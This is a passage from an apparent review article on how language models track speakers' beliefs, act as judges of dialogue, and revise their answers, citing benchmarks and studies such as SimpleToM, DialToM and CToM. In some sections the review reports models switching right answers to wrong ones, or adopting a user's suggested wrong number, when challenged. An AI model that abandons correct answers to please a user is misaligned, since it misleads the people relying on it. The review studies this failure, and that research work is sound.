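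Six of these dialogues, with 1,142 utterances in all, have video from a camera on the searcher's head. After every utterance, annotators updated a nine-entry record of each person's beliefs, goals and commitments, what each thinks the other believes, and what they both believe.

Three models kept such records from the transcripts: OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemma, a small model with 8.5 billion parameters. Two people also kept records without the video, first separately and then together to settle their disagreements. Records that two people made with the video served as the reference.

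A language-model judge then compared each record with the reference and sorted the mismatches into four types. A contradiction is a belief that the reference rules out. A false belief names the wrong thing, such as a green box when the director means a pink one. An unsupported belief is one the reference neither confirms nor rules out, and an omission is something in the reference that the record leaves out. The table shows mismatches per 100 utterances across all six dialogues.

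| Record by | Contradictions | False beliefs | Unsupported beliefs | Omissions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16 | 2 | 56 | 35 | 108 |
| Gemma | 71 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 111 |
| People without video | 84 | 0 | 20 | 34 | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82 | 2 | 132 | 81 | 297 |

People without video had more mismatches than two of the models, so part of the difficulty comes from the transcript, which often doesn't show where the searcher is standing or looking. But people added fewer unsupported beliefs than any model. Claude's high total of unsupported beliefs may partly reflect how much it wrote, since a model that often records "no change" has fewer chances to add one.

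The first half-minute of the first dialogue shows how models add unsupported beliefs. At 3 seconds, one speaker says only "okay so um", and Claude correctly records no change. At 22 seconds, the director says there is a cubicle on the searcher's right and asks whether there is also a door straight ahead. Here o3-mini records a new goal for the director, to confirm features of the surroundings, which the reference doesn't contain. At 27 seconds, a speaker says only "yes", and Gemma records a belief that the searcher knows where the cubicle and a platform are. The reference doesn't contain that belief either.

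Gemma's inference has a precedent in the models' instructions, which include an example where a "yes" about a filing cabinet justifies recording that the director thinks the searcher has seen the cabinet. Gemma seems to have made the same inference about objects that the "yes" here may not have covered. A person reading the transcript might do the same, and only the video shows that the inference goes too far.

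### What the judge costs the conclusion

Each model judged its own records, and Claude judged the people's. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz manually checked the mismatches the judges reported in the first dialogue.

| Record by | Judge | Mismatches reported | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 (88%) |
| Gemma | Gemma | 186 | 147 (79%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 (73%) |
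| People without video | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 (52%) |

By the judges' count, people did slightly worse than o3-mini and Gemma in this dialogue, but they did best by a wide margin if we count only the correct reports. The judges' mistakes therefore changed the ranking in the only dialogue that anyone checked, and they could have changed it in the other five. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that Claude may have inflated the count for people, and they recommend using a single separate judge for all the records.

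The check also covers only the mismatches that the judges reported. Gemma, judging its own records, reported a single omission in 1,142 utterances. It may have filled in almost every entry, or it may be bad at noticing what is missing. We can't tell which from these results.

The contradictions are also hard to interpret because the paper and the judge's instructions define them differently. The paper defines a contradiction as the searcher and the director holding opposite beliefs. A faulty map could easily cause this, and an accurate record should show it. The judge's instructions define a contradiction as a conflict between two records.

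The finding about unsupported beliefs is more reliable. Even if every incorrect report in the first dialogue concerned an unsupported belief, Gemma would still have 23 such reports, o3-mini 64 and Claude 86, compared with at most 8 for people. But all three models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

### Knowing what Mary knows

A judge also has to use what it has worked out about the speakers. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, provided the first clear measurement of how far models fall short here. They had models write short stories and kept the 1,147 that three annotators all approved. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

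- Is Mary aware of the mould? (No, because she can't see into the can.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Psychologists call the ability to answer the first question explicit theory of mind, and the ability to answer the other two applied theory of mind. Random guessing is right 50% of the time on each question.

| Model | States the belief | Predicts the behaviour | Judges the behaviour |
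|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

A score of 15% on a question with two answers is well below chance, which means that the model repeatedly makes the same mistake. The mistake can be to attribute its own knowledge to a character, as GPT-4o does in its written reasoning about another story. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicts that the neighbour will keep away and alert animal control, because a neighbour who knew or suspected that there was a snake would put safety first.

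A bias towards negative answers could explain some of the low scores. Every story is about someone who lacks a piece of information, so the right answer to the first question is always no, and the right answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A model with this bias would do well on the first question and badly on the third, whatever it understood about Mary. Gu and colleagues tried several wordings of the third question, and none raised any of three models above 30%, but a preference for the cautious verdict could persist across wordings. A bias towards negative answers can't explain the errors on the second question, which offers a choice between two actions.

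Reminding the models of their own answer to the first question helped a lot. With that answer in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and 84.1% on judging it, and GPT-4o's rose to 82.8% and 42.2%. Telling models to think step by step helped less, and all three models in this experiment stayed below 40% on judging. The two methods worked best together. With a reminder and more guided reasoning, GPT-4o reached 93.5% and 94.7%, according to Ai2's *Applying theory of mind*, a summary by the institute where several of the researchers worked. So these models could make the inference but often didn't unless the prompt guided them towards it.

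Saxena, Janzen and Maaß tested three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026) and reported that such help can have side effects. When Llama-3.1-8B first saw an answered question about a related story, its accuracy on predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its accuracy on judging behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The scores also seem to depend on how researchers run the test, because the same model scored 54.6% on judging behaviour in the study by Gu and colleagues.

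### Forecasting how a real dialogue continues

A model wrote Mary's two-sentence story, but *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations between people, drawn from counselling sessions, emotional-support chats and attempts at persuasion. In its first task, a model reads a passage of dialogue and picks the right description of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust in the other person. In the second, the model is given correct descriptions of all six, without the dialogue, and picks the continuation that fits them. Both tasks offer four options, so guessing gets 25%. The table gives ranges across the three kinds of conversation.

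| Model | States the speaker's mind | Forecasts the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |

GPT-5 did worse than guessing, so something about the wrong options must have led it to choose them. GPT-4o had written them to resemble the right one closely. They may have followed the descriptions more neatly than real people do, though this is a guess. When Yadav and colleagues took the wrong options from unrelated dialogues instead, GPT-5 got 95% right on the counselling sessions, so its trouble was with telling similar continuations apart.

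Such distinctions can be too fine for people to agree on. The people who checked the forecasting questions disagreed so often that only 54% were kept. Two experts then answered 20 of those. A professional counsellor got all 20 right, and one of the researchers got 16, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests that the remaining questions do have answers, but the sample is small.

Crowdworkers scored only 24% to 32% on the first task, about what guessing would give, even though the checkers had largely agreed on the answers. Yadav and colleagues attribute the low scores to the crowdworkers' wandering attention. If they are right, comparing these scores with the models' doesn't show that models read speakers better than attentive people do.

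Yadav and colleagues also argue that Gemini 3 Pro's skill can be passed on to another model. When they gave its written reasoning to the smaller Mistral 24B, Mistral's score on the counselling sessions rose from 6% to 60%. With GPT-5's reasoning, it reached only 7%. They had masked references to the answer letters, but the reasoning still ruled out options one by one, so Mistral could often have inferred the other model's choice. Since Gemini was usually right and GPT-5 usually wrong, copying their answers would be enough to produce this pattern.

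The forecasting scores also don't measure how well models would judge, because a judge normally has the dialogue, and models did steadily better as the researchers restored it. But Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that not all language models have this gap. Google has since replaced that model, and *DialToM* doesn't cover its successors or GPT-6. On the *CoMMET* test (March 2026), newer models were nearly perfect on simple questions about beliefs but weaker when they had to explain why a character was surprised or confused. Some, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave wrong explanations.

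### Changing someone's mind in a group

*Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) tests whether models can work out how a remark would change what people think and feel. Its benchmark, SocialMindChange, has 1,200 invented situations, each with four characters and five connected scenes. One character tries to support another, for example by easing the other's shame without driving a rival out of the discussion. Models answer multiple-choice questions about what the supporter should say next, how and why everyone's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions will change as a result, and which plan for all five scenes would work.

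Five graduate students averaged 76.6%, while nine models averaged 22.4%. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 48.9%. The models' average is weak evidence about current models because all nine date from 2024 or earlier, several are small, and DeepSeek-V2 scored only 4%, so low that its answers may not have been in the required form.

GPT-4o was better at choosing the next remark than at answering questions about what would change and why. It chose the right remark 62% to 77% of the time, and on one group of these questions it beat the students. On the questions about change, it got only 33% to 41% right, while the students got 75% to 79%. In longer versions with seven scenes, its accuracy fell from 46% on the first change to 21% in the middle of the story. Cutting the later scenes raised its accuracy in the middle to 35%, so some of the errors came from the length of the text.

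Liang and Nakamura also checked whether GPT-4o correctly identified the characters' current states before it predicted a change. It got both right in 9% to 10% of cases. In another 14% to 22%, it predicted the change correctly but had the current states wrong, so most of its correct predictions followed an incorrect reading of the characters. A correct reading still seemed to help, since by these figures GPT-4o's predictions were right about half the time after a correct reading and about a fifth of the time after an incorrect one.

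### From a belief to a verdict

Suppose a user tells an assistant that their phone is full and asks how to delete all their photos at once, adding that the cloud copies will still be there. On this phone, deleting a photo also deletes its cloud copy. The assistant gives clear, accurate instructions but doesn't mention this. If a developer asks a judge model what the user believes, it may correctly answer that the user wrongly expects the copies to survive. But the same judge may pass the reply as clear and accurate when asked only whether it was good.

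We infer that a judge would sometimes pass a bad reply even after naming the confusion that makes it bad. None of these studies had a model state a speaker's belief and then grade a reply to that speaker, with human labels for both steps. Such an experiment would measure how often this happens.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) provides the closest evidence. Models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. A judge model assessed whether the players' stated beliefs were consistent with their behaviour, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of three people. Most disagreements arose because the judge focused on the action and neglected the belief. It rated a player consistent as long as the move was legal, even when the player's justification made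 no sense. This is direct evidence of a judge approving behaviour without using the belief behind it, but it doesn't show whether the judge had understood the belief.

The third question in *SimpleToM* also asks for a verdict, but on an action in a story. When the models got it wrong, they were usually too harsh, blaming Mary for ignoring something she couldn't have known. A model judging conversations could likewise blame an assistant for ignoring facts it never had, especially if the judge's prompt includes those facts, such as the other speaker's private goal. Saxena and colleagues warn of this kind of unfairness in systems that assess people's actions in law or medicine. In the photo example, the same mistake would make a judge too lenient, because it would assume the user already knows that the copies will disappear.

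Other results are consistent with this account but don't test it. SocialArena's annotators complained more about what models did in a situation than about what the models noticed, but those models were writing replies rather than judging them. In MultiChallenge, the judges improved when they were given a specific question about nuts, but that question made both steps unnecessary, so the improvement doesn't show which step they had been missing.

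The results with reminders suggest a simple remedy. A developer could have the judge first write down what each speaker knows and wants, and then include those notes in the grading prompt. Training a model to predict the user's next reply is another way to make it use such information, but it takes more work. Notes won't be enough for every judge, since Llama-3.1-405B still got only 25.8% of SimpleToM's judgments right with a reminder. They could also do harm if the judge writes down beliefs that the transcript doesn't support, as all three models did in the search task. Extra information can make a judge too strict, as the policy did with GPT-5.6 Sol in the customer-service study, so a developer who adds notes should also count how many good replies the judge now rejects.

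## Self-correction with and without outside feedback

In self-correction, a model answers, criticises its answer, and uses the criticism to rewrite the answer. This improves answers only if the criticism distinguishes good ones from bad ones. In mathematics and programming, researchers can measure how often it does so. In conversation, the most useful criticism usually comes from the other person, and it is often hard to interpret.

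### The arithmetic of revising

Revising can fix a wrong answer, but it can also break a right one. If a share p of the first answers is right, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × share of wrong answers fixed − p × share of right answers broken

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) reports one case of gain and one of loss. Two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each attempted the same 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again with the other's worked solution in the prompt.

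| | Mistral, given Llama's solutions | Llama, given Mistral's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 173 of 500 | 419 of 500 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 263 of 327 (80.4%) | 32 of 81 (39.5%) |
| Right answers broken | 10 of 173 (5.8%) | 114 of 419 (27.2%) |
| Accuracy before and after | 34.6%, 85.2% | 83.8%, 67.4% |

For Mistral, the formula gives 0.654 × 0.804 − 0.346 × 0.058 = 0.506, a gain of 50.6 points. For Llama, it gives 0.162 × 0.395 − 0.838 × 0.272 = −0.164, a loss of 16.4 points. The feedback here came from another model, but the same arithmetic applies when a model criticises itself.

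The more accurate a model's first answers are, the harder it is for revision to improve its accuracy, because there are more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. At 75% accuracy, revision must fix wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it breaks right ones. At 95%, the ratio must exceed 19. If Llama had fixed and broken answers at the same rates but started with an accuracy below about 59%, Mistral's solutions would have improved its accuracy.

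The formula also shows why the criticism has to separate good answers from bad. Suppose a critic flags some answers, and the model replaces each flagged answer with a fresh attempt that is no better than the first. If all the questions are equally hard, then:

change in accuracy = p × (1 − p) × (share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged)

A critic that flags right and wrong answers equally often doesn't change average accuracy, however many answers the model rewrites. If the model is right 80% of the time and the critic flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, replacing each flagged answer with a fresh attempt raises accuracy by 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. A critic that also explains the mistake could do better, since the second attempt would then be better than a fresh one. But a model can detect an error and still fail to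 fix it. For example, in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected only 26.8%.

### Early gains that depended on the correct answers

By 2023, several papers had reported large gains from self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that some of these gains depended on access to the correct answers. In those experiments, a program checked each answer against the correct one and let the model revise only wrong answers, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without this check. The table shows the percentage of right answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

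| Model and test | First answer | Revised with correct answers available | Revised twice without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Even the largest gain may have involved little reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that learns its answer is wrong can guess among the other four. Two such guesses would fix half of the errors and raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

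GPT-4's result on GSM8K shows how little a strong model can gain from revising its answers. It got 191 of 200 problems right at first and 183 after one round of revision. It had only nine wrong answers to fix, and Reitich calculates that it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues found another flaw in a study where models had to write text using a list of required words. The prompt for the criticism stage included more complete instructions than the first prompt. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

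The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on general tasks just by being prompted to criticise them. Models could revise well when they had reliable feedback, so the weak step was the criticism. Self-correction did work with outside information, such as the result of running a program, and after training on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples. It also worked when a model could check an answer in parts, such as each name in a list of politicians born in New York. A reply to the friend who lost a job is harder to split up, because every sentence can be kind and true while the reply as a whole misses what the friend wanted.

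### Newer evidence from tasks with known answers

Both of those papers describe older models, from before developers began training models to reason at length. Newer models often correct themselves while writing the answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, using mathematics problems and seven open models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution (a token is a word or part of one). Another model then inserted an error, and the first model continued from the altered text as if it had written it.

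With planted errors, DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length, solved 89.3% of GSM8K problems, down from 96.4% without them. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the much smaller Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. In one solution, Llama continued from a planted overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then noted that the problem gave 1.2 and recalculated. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors like this one may be easier to catch than a model's own. The overtime error also contradicted the problem statement, which Llama could reread.

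Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied a different use of criticism, in which one model keeps producing new answers until a verifier accepts one. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions covering logic puzzles, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Their measure is:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

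Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of about 22 points over the original 60%. A verifier that accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers has a gain of zero.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from verifiers in a different model family. Verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong answer the more it resembled what they would have written. The strongest models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, probably because they already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

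Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. They didn't test conversation, but judging a reply to a friend seems closer to factual recall. A model that misreads what the friend wants when writing a reply will probably misread it again when checking the reply.

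*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved the verifier itself for programming, robotics and medical tasks that agents carry out in many steps. A model acting as a judge normally outputs its most probable score. This method instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model gives a score of 15 a probability of 60% and a score of 16 a probability of 40%, the result is 15.4, which can separate two attempts that would otherwise tie at 15. The method also repeats each check and scores several criteria separately.

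On programming tasks, the verifier preferred the successful attempt in 77.5% of pairs when it used finer scores, up from 73.1%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, while each criterion alone gave 75% to 76%. The verifier still chose wrongly in more than one pair in five, even though the record of each attempt often contained the evidence it needed. In one pair, the successful agent had compared its faster database query with the original on the real database, while the other agent had tested only on a new database it had made. Averaging makes better use of such evidence, but it can't supply facts missing from the record, such as what a user had hoped to hear.

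### Repair

Linguists use the term "repair" for how speakers deal with problems in speaking, hearing and understanding. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) described repair as an organised practice. Schegloff's later paper, *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation*, explained that they chose "repair" over "correction" because these problems need not involve an error.

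Suppose Ana says "Let's meet at the bank", Ben asks "The river bank?" and Ana answers "No, the one on the High Street." Ana's first sentence contains no mistake. Ben starts the repair by guessing what she meant, and Ana completes it. He could also have asked "Huh?" or "Where?", but his guess tells Ana more about what went wrong. If he had misunderstood without noticing and answered "I'll bring the fishing rods", Ana could have spotted the misunderstanding from his reply. Each turn therefore lets the previous speaker check whether the other person understood.

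People give this kind of feedback often and with little effort. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, found that listeners signalled trouble in similar ways in all 12 languages they studied. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, reports that they did so about once every 1.4 minutes, and cites evidence that people initiate repair less often when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. A chatbot should therefore not take a lack of objections as strong evidence that it has understood.

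### Committing to an answer too early

Sometimes the user's next message shows that the assistant's earlier answer was wrong without saying so. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split ordinary instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal no more than one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers "three hours" before it learns about the melting has to change its answer to five.

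Across 15 models and six tasks, including programming, mathematics and summarising, models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. They kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces did not explain the drop. With several messages, the models' best attempts at each task were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

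Laban and colleagues attribute this largely to models that propose a full solution too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answer. In one experiment that supports this explanation, the user repeated all the information in a final message. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored when it got the original instruction at the start. The model had everything it needed by then, so something in the earlier exchange was still lowering its score.

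Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do worse when an instruction is spread over several messages because they misunderstand what users mean, not because they lack ability. Training results are consistent with this. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even the leading models still do worse in multi-turn conversation, but they trained small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The models learned from their own answers to the complete instruction, so they already had much of the ability they had seemed to lack.

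### When the user objects

A user can also challenge an answer openly. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) put about 5,100 mathematics questions to five models in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* and challenged every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked the same about the specific answer, or suggested another number with "Shouldn't it be 36?" The table shows the results for the questions that had an answer, about half of the total, with ranges across the three challenges.

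| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | 62% at best |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 resisted correction, while the DeepSeek model fixed the most errors but also changed many right answers to wrong ones. It started at 95% accuracy, so it had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. At these rates, "Are you sure?" would lower its accuracy to about 57%. An appendix to the paper gives an average of 37% across the three challenges, which doesn't fit these rates, but the loss is large either way.

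The other questions, such as one about rows that each contain −6 crayons, had no answer, and a model was right if it pointed this out. The DeepSeek model did so 18% of the time at first and 54% after a challenge. So the same challenges lowered this model's accuracy on the questions it usually got right and raised it on those it usually got wrong, as the formula for revision predicts.

Claude gave the suggested number, 36, as the answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unanswerable questions, while GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt it. Because 36 was always wrong, the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o weighs suggestions well.

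*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested what happens when a user suggests the correct answer to a short factual question. The small model Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that it repeated when the user asked again. Asking more times fixed two of them and starting a fresh chat fixed none, but stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. A plausible wrong suggestion also turned many right answers into wrong ones, so the model was largely following the suggestion whether or not it was true. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", the model changed right answers to wrong ones and fixed almost no wrong ones.

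Challenging a model's answer without giving it new information can help if the model has enough space to reason before answering again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens before its final answer, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and changed 8% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy hardly changed. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and changed 14% of its right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Challenges may have helped so little in Tran's study because the questions called for brief answers and depended on recall.

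Lee challenged every answer, right or wrong, and so did Lachenmaier and colleagues. The challenge therefore carried no information about whether the answer was right, and any improvement came from making the model think again. Real users are more selective, but their objections can still mislead. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and its users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, users object to 60 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so most of their objections are mistaken even though they are far more likely to object to a wrong answer. If the assistant were right only half the time, users would object to 300 wrong answers and 50 right ones, and the assistant should usually change its answer when challenged.

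The assistant can't tell from "Are you sure?" alone whether the user has spotted an error, has misunderstood something, or is testing whether it will back down. If the user gives a reason, the assistant can check it. A user who disputes a sum may be wrong, and the assistant can recalculate it. But a friend who answers an offer of job listings with "That's not what I need right now" knows better than the assistant what they need, and a model trained to stick to its answers in mathematics would be wrong to do so here. The friend still hasn't said what would help, so the assistant has to ask or guess again. It has also already sent the unwelcome reply, which is one reason to try to predict the reaction beforehand.

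## Revising a reply by modelling the other speaker

An assistant that could predict how the friend would react to job listings might not send them. Collaborative Theory of Mind (CToM), which Zeng and colleagues published in October 2026, trains an assistant to predict such reactions and revise its drafts accordingly. As in ordinary self-correction, the model still criticises its own drafts, but it has learned from users' replies what to criticise.

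### How CToM writes a reply

At each turn, the assistant goes through these steps:

1. It writes a short plan about what is still uncertain and whether the user could settle it.
2. It chooses to ask, draft or commit. Asking sends the user a question. Committing submits the last draft the user saw and ends the conversation.
3. If it chooses to draft, it writes a complete answer, which the user can't see yet.
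4. It writes the reply it expects from the user, in the user's own voice.
5. A program looks for signs of dissatisfaction in the predicted reply. If it finds any, the assistant writes a new draft and a new prediction, with the earlier ones in view. It can revise up to three times.
6. It sends the latest draft, and the user responds.

In one example, a user wants a document with a section on Ultron, a Marvel character. A model without this training sends a long draft immediately, and the user has to correct it twice. CToM first asks about the tone. It then writes a hidden draft, predicts that the user will find the Ultron section weak, and rewrites it. The user accepts the first draft they see.

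### Training the predictions

The assistant, Qwen3-8B, practises with a simulated user played by the larger Qwen3-32B. The user's actual reply shows whether the assistant correctly predicted the response to the draft it sent, but the conversation contains no replies to the drafts it discarded. After each conversation, the training program therefore asks the simulated user how it would have replied to each discarded draft. Zeng and colleagues call these answers counterfactual replies. Collecting them from people would be hard, because each person might have to respond to three extra drafts at every turn.

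Both kinds of reply serve as targets for the predictions:

prediction loss = −average over drafts of (log P(user's reply) / number of tokens in the reply)

P is the probability the assistant assigns to the user's reply, given the conversation and the drafts so far. The loss is 0.69 if the assistant gives each token of the reply a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gives each token 90%.

The assistant also earns a reward for the conversation as a whole:

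reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

effort = 0.5 × share of allowed turns used + 0.1 × share of the user's token allowance used + 0.4 × share of the assistant's token allowance used

The task score runs from 0 to 1. Hidden drafts don't count as effort, and there is no separate reward for accurate predictions. The assistant has four conversations about each task, and a training method called GRPO makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

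The effort penalty never exceeds 0.01, but it can strongly affect training because GRPO divides each conversation's difference from the average reward by the spread of the four rewards. If all four conversations solve the problem, effort alone determines which of them the training reinforces.

Training minimises the GRPO loss and the prediction loss together. The prediction loss has a weight of 0.1, and a separate cap limits its influence on the model to half that of the GRPO loss.

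### What prediction training added

The table shows task scores out of 100, with standard errors. "Ordinary reinforcement learning" used the same reward but a simpler prompt without hidden drafts or predictions. "CToM without prediction training" kept the drafts, predictions and revisions but left out the prediction loss.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 69.1 ± 2.0 | 34.0 ± 3.2 | 13.7 ± 0.4 |
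| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 ± 1.7 | 48.9 ± 3.2 | 17.9 ± 0.3 |
| CToM without prediction training | 77.8 ± 1.8 | 47.0 ± 3.1 | 18.0 ± 0.4 |
| CToM | 79.6 ± 1.7 | 51.1 ± 3.1 | 19.1 ± 0.5 |

CToM scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but the difference on coding was well within sampling error. On mathematics, 3.7 points of the 5.5-point gain came from the new prompt and the revision loop, and 1.8 came from prediction training. On writing, nearly all of the gain came from prediction training.

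None of the differences between the last two rows is statistically reliable on its own. Zeng and colleagues also tested the prediction loss without an effort penalty, and it again raised the score on every task, by 5.0 points on mathematics, 6.3 on coding and 1.1 on writing. The consistent direction is better evidence than any single comparison, but the standard errors don't include any variation between training runs.

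CToM scored 1.2 points higher on writing than ordinary reinforcement learning, but it needed almost four replies from the user. The assistant trained with ordinary reinforcement learning submitted its first draft without consulting the user. Compared with the same loop without it, prediction training reduced the number of user replies by 17% on writing and 8% on coding.

The predictions themselves improved, but they were still often wrong. Zeng and colleagues compared them with the simulated user's actual replies by calculating an F1 score from the words they shared and by having GPT-4o-mini rate how well each prediction anticipated the substance of the reply. Both measures run from 0 to 100.

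| Task | Shared words, untrained | Shared words, no prediction training | Shared words, CToM | Judge's rating, no prediction training | Judge's rating, CToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.9 | 14.0 | 19.7 | 29.9 | 46.6 |
| Coding | 14.0 | 12.8 | 43.8 | 30.4 | 47.1 |
| Writing | 10.5 | 15.8 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 41.7 |

Under the judge's instructions, a score of 40 means a weak match that differs substantially in meaning or intent, and 60 means the prediction is in the right general direction but lacks the key specifics. CToM's averages fall between the two, though they could combine some excellent predictions with many poor ones. For example, the simulated coding user answers "ok" when it finds nothing wrong with a program, and correctly predicting that reply gets full marks.

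### Where verification still enters

CToM doesn't need a judge during training because each task has a deterministic check: a reference answer for mathematics, unit tests for code and ROUGE-L for documents.

The simulated user also has information for checking the assistant's work, which in mathematics is the reference answer, and it says whether the assistant's answer is right. Predicting its reply therefore mostly means guessing whether the answer is correct, which requires mathematics more than insight into anyone's beliefs. The conversation continues until the assistant gives the right answer or runs out of turns, so an objection reveals that the answer was wrong. The same kind of information inflated early results on self-correction. But ordinary reinforcement learning had the same help, so this doesn't explain CToM's lead.

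In coding, the simulated user knows the full specification, and in writing it has the author's notes and a target length. The assistant has to get this information by asking or by showing a draft and waiting for a correction. After training, questions made up 33% of its choices in writing, 3% in coding and none in mathematics. When Zeng and colleagues changed the training to encourage questions, scores fell on all three tasks, by 7.1 points on mathematics, 2.1 on coding and 0.3 on writing. A faulty program does this user little harm, since they can reply with the missing requirement, but a tactless message to the friend does harm that an effort penalty based on turns and tokens would not measure.

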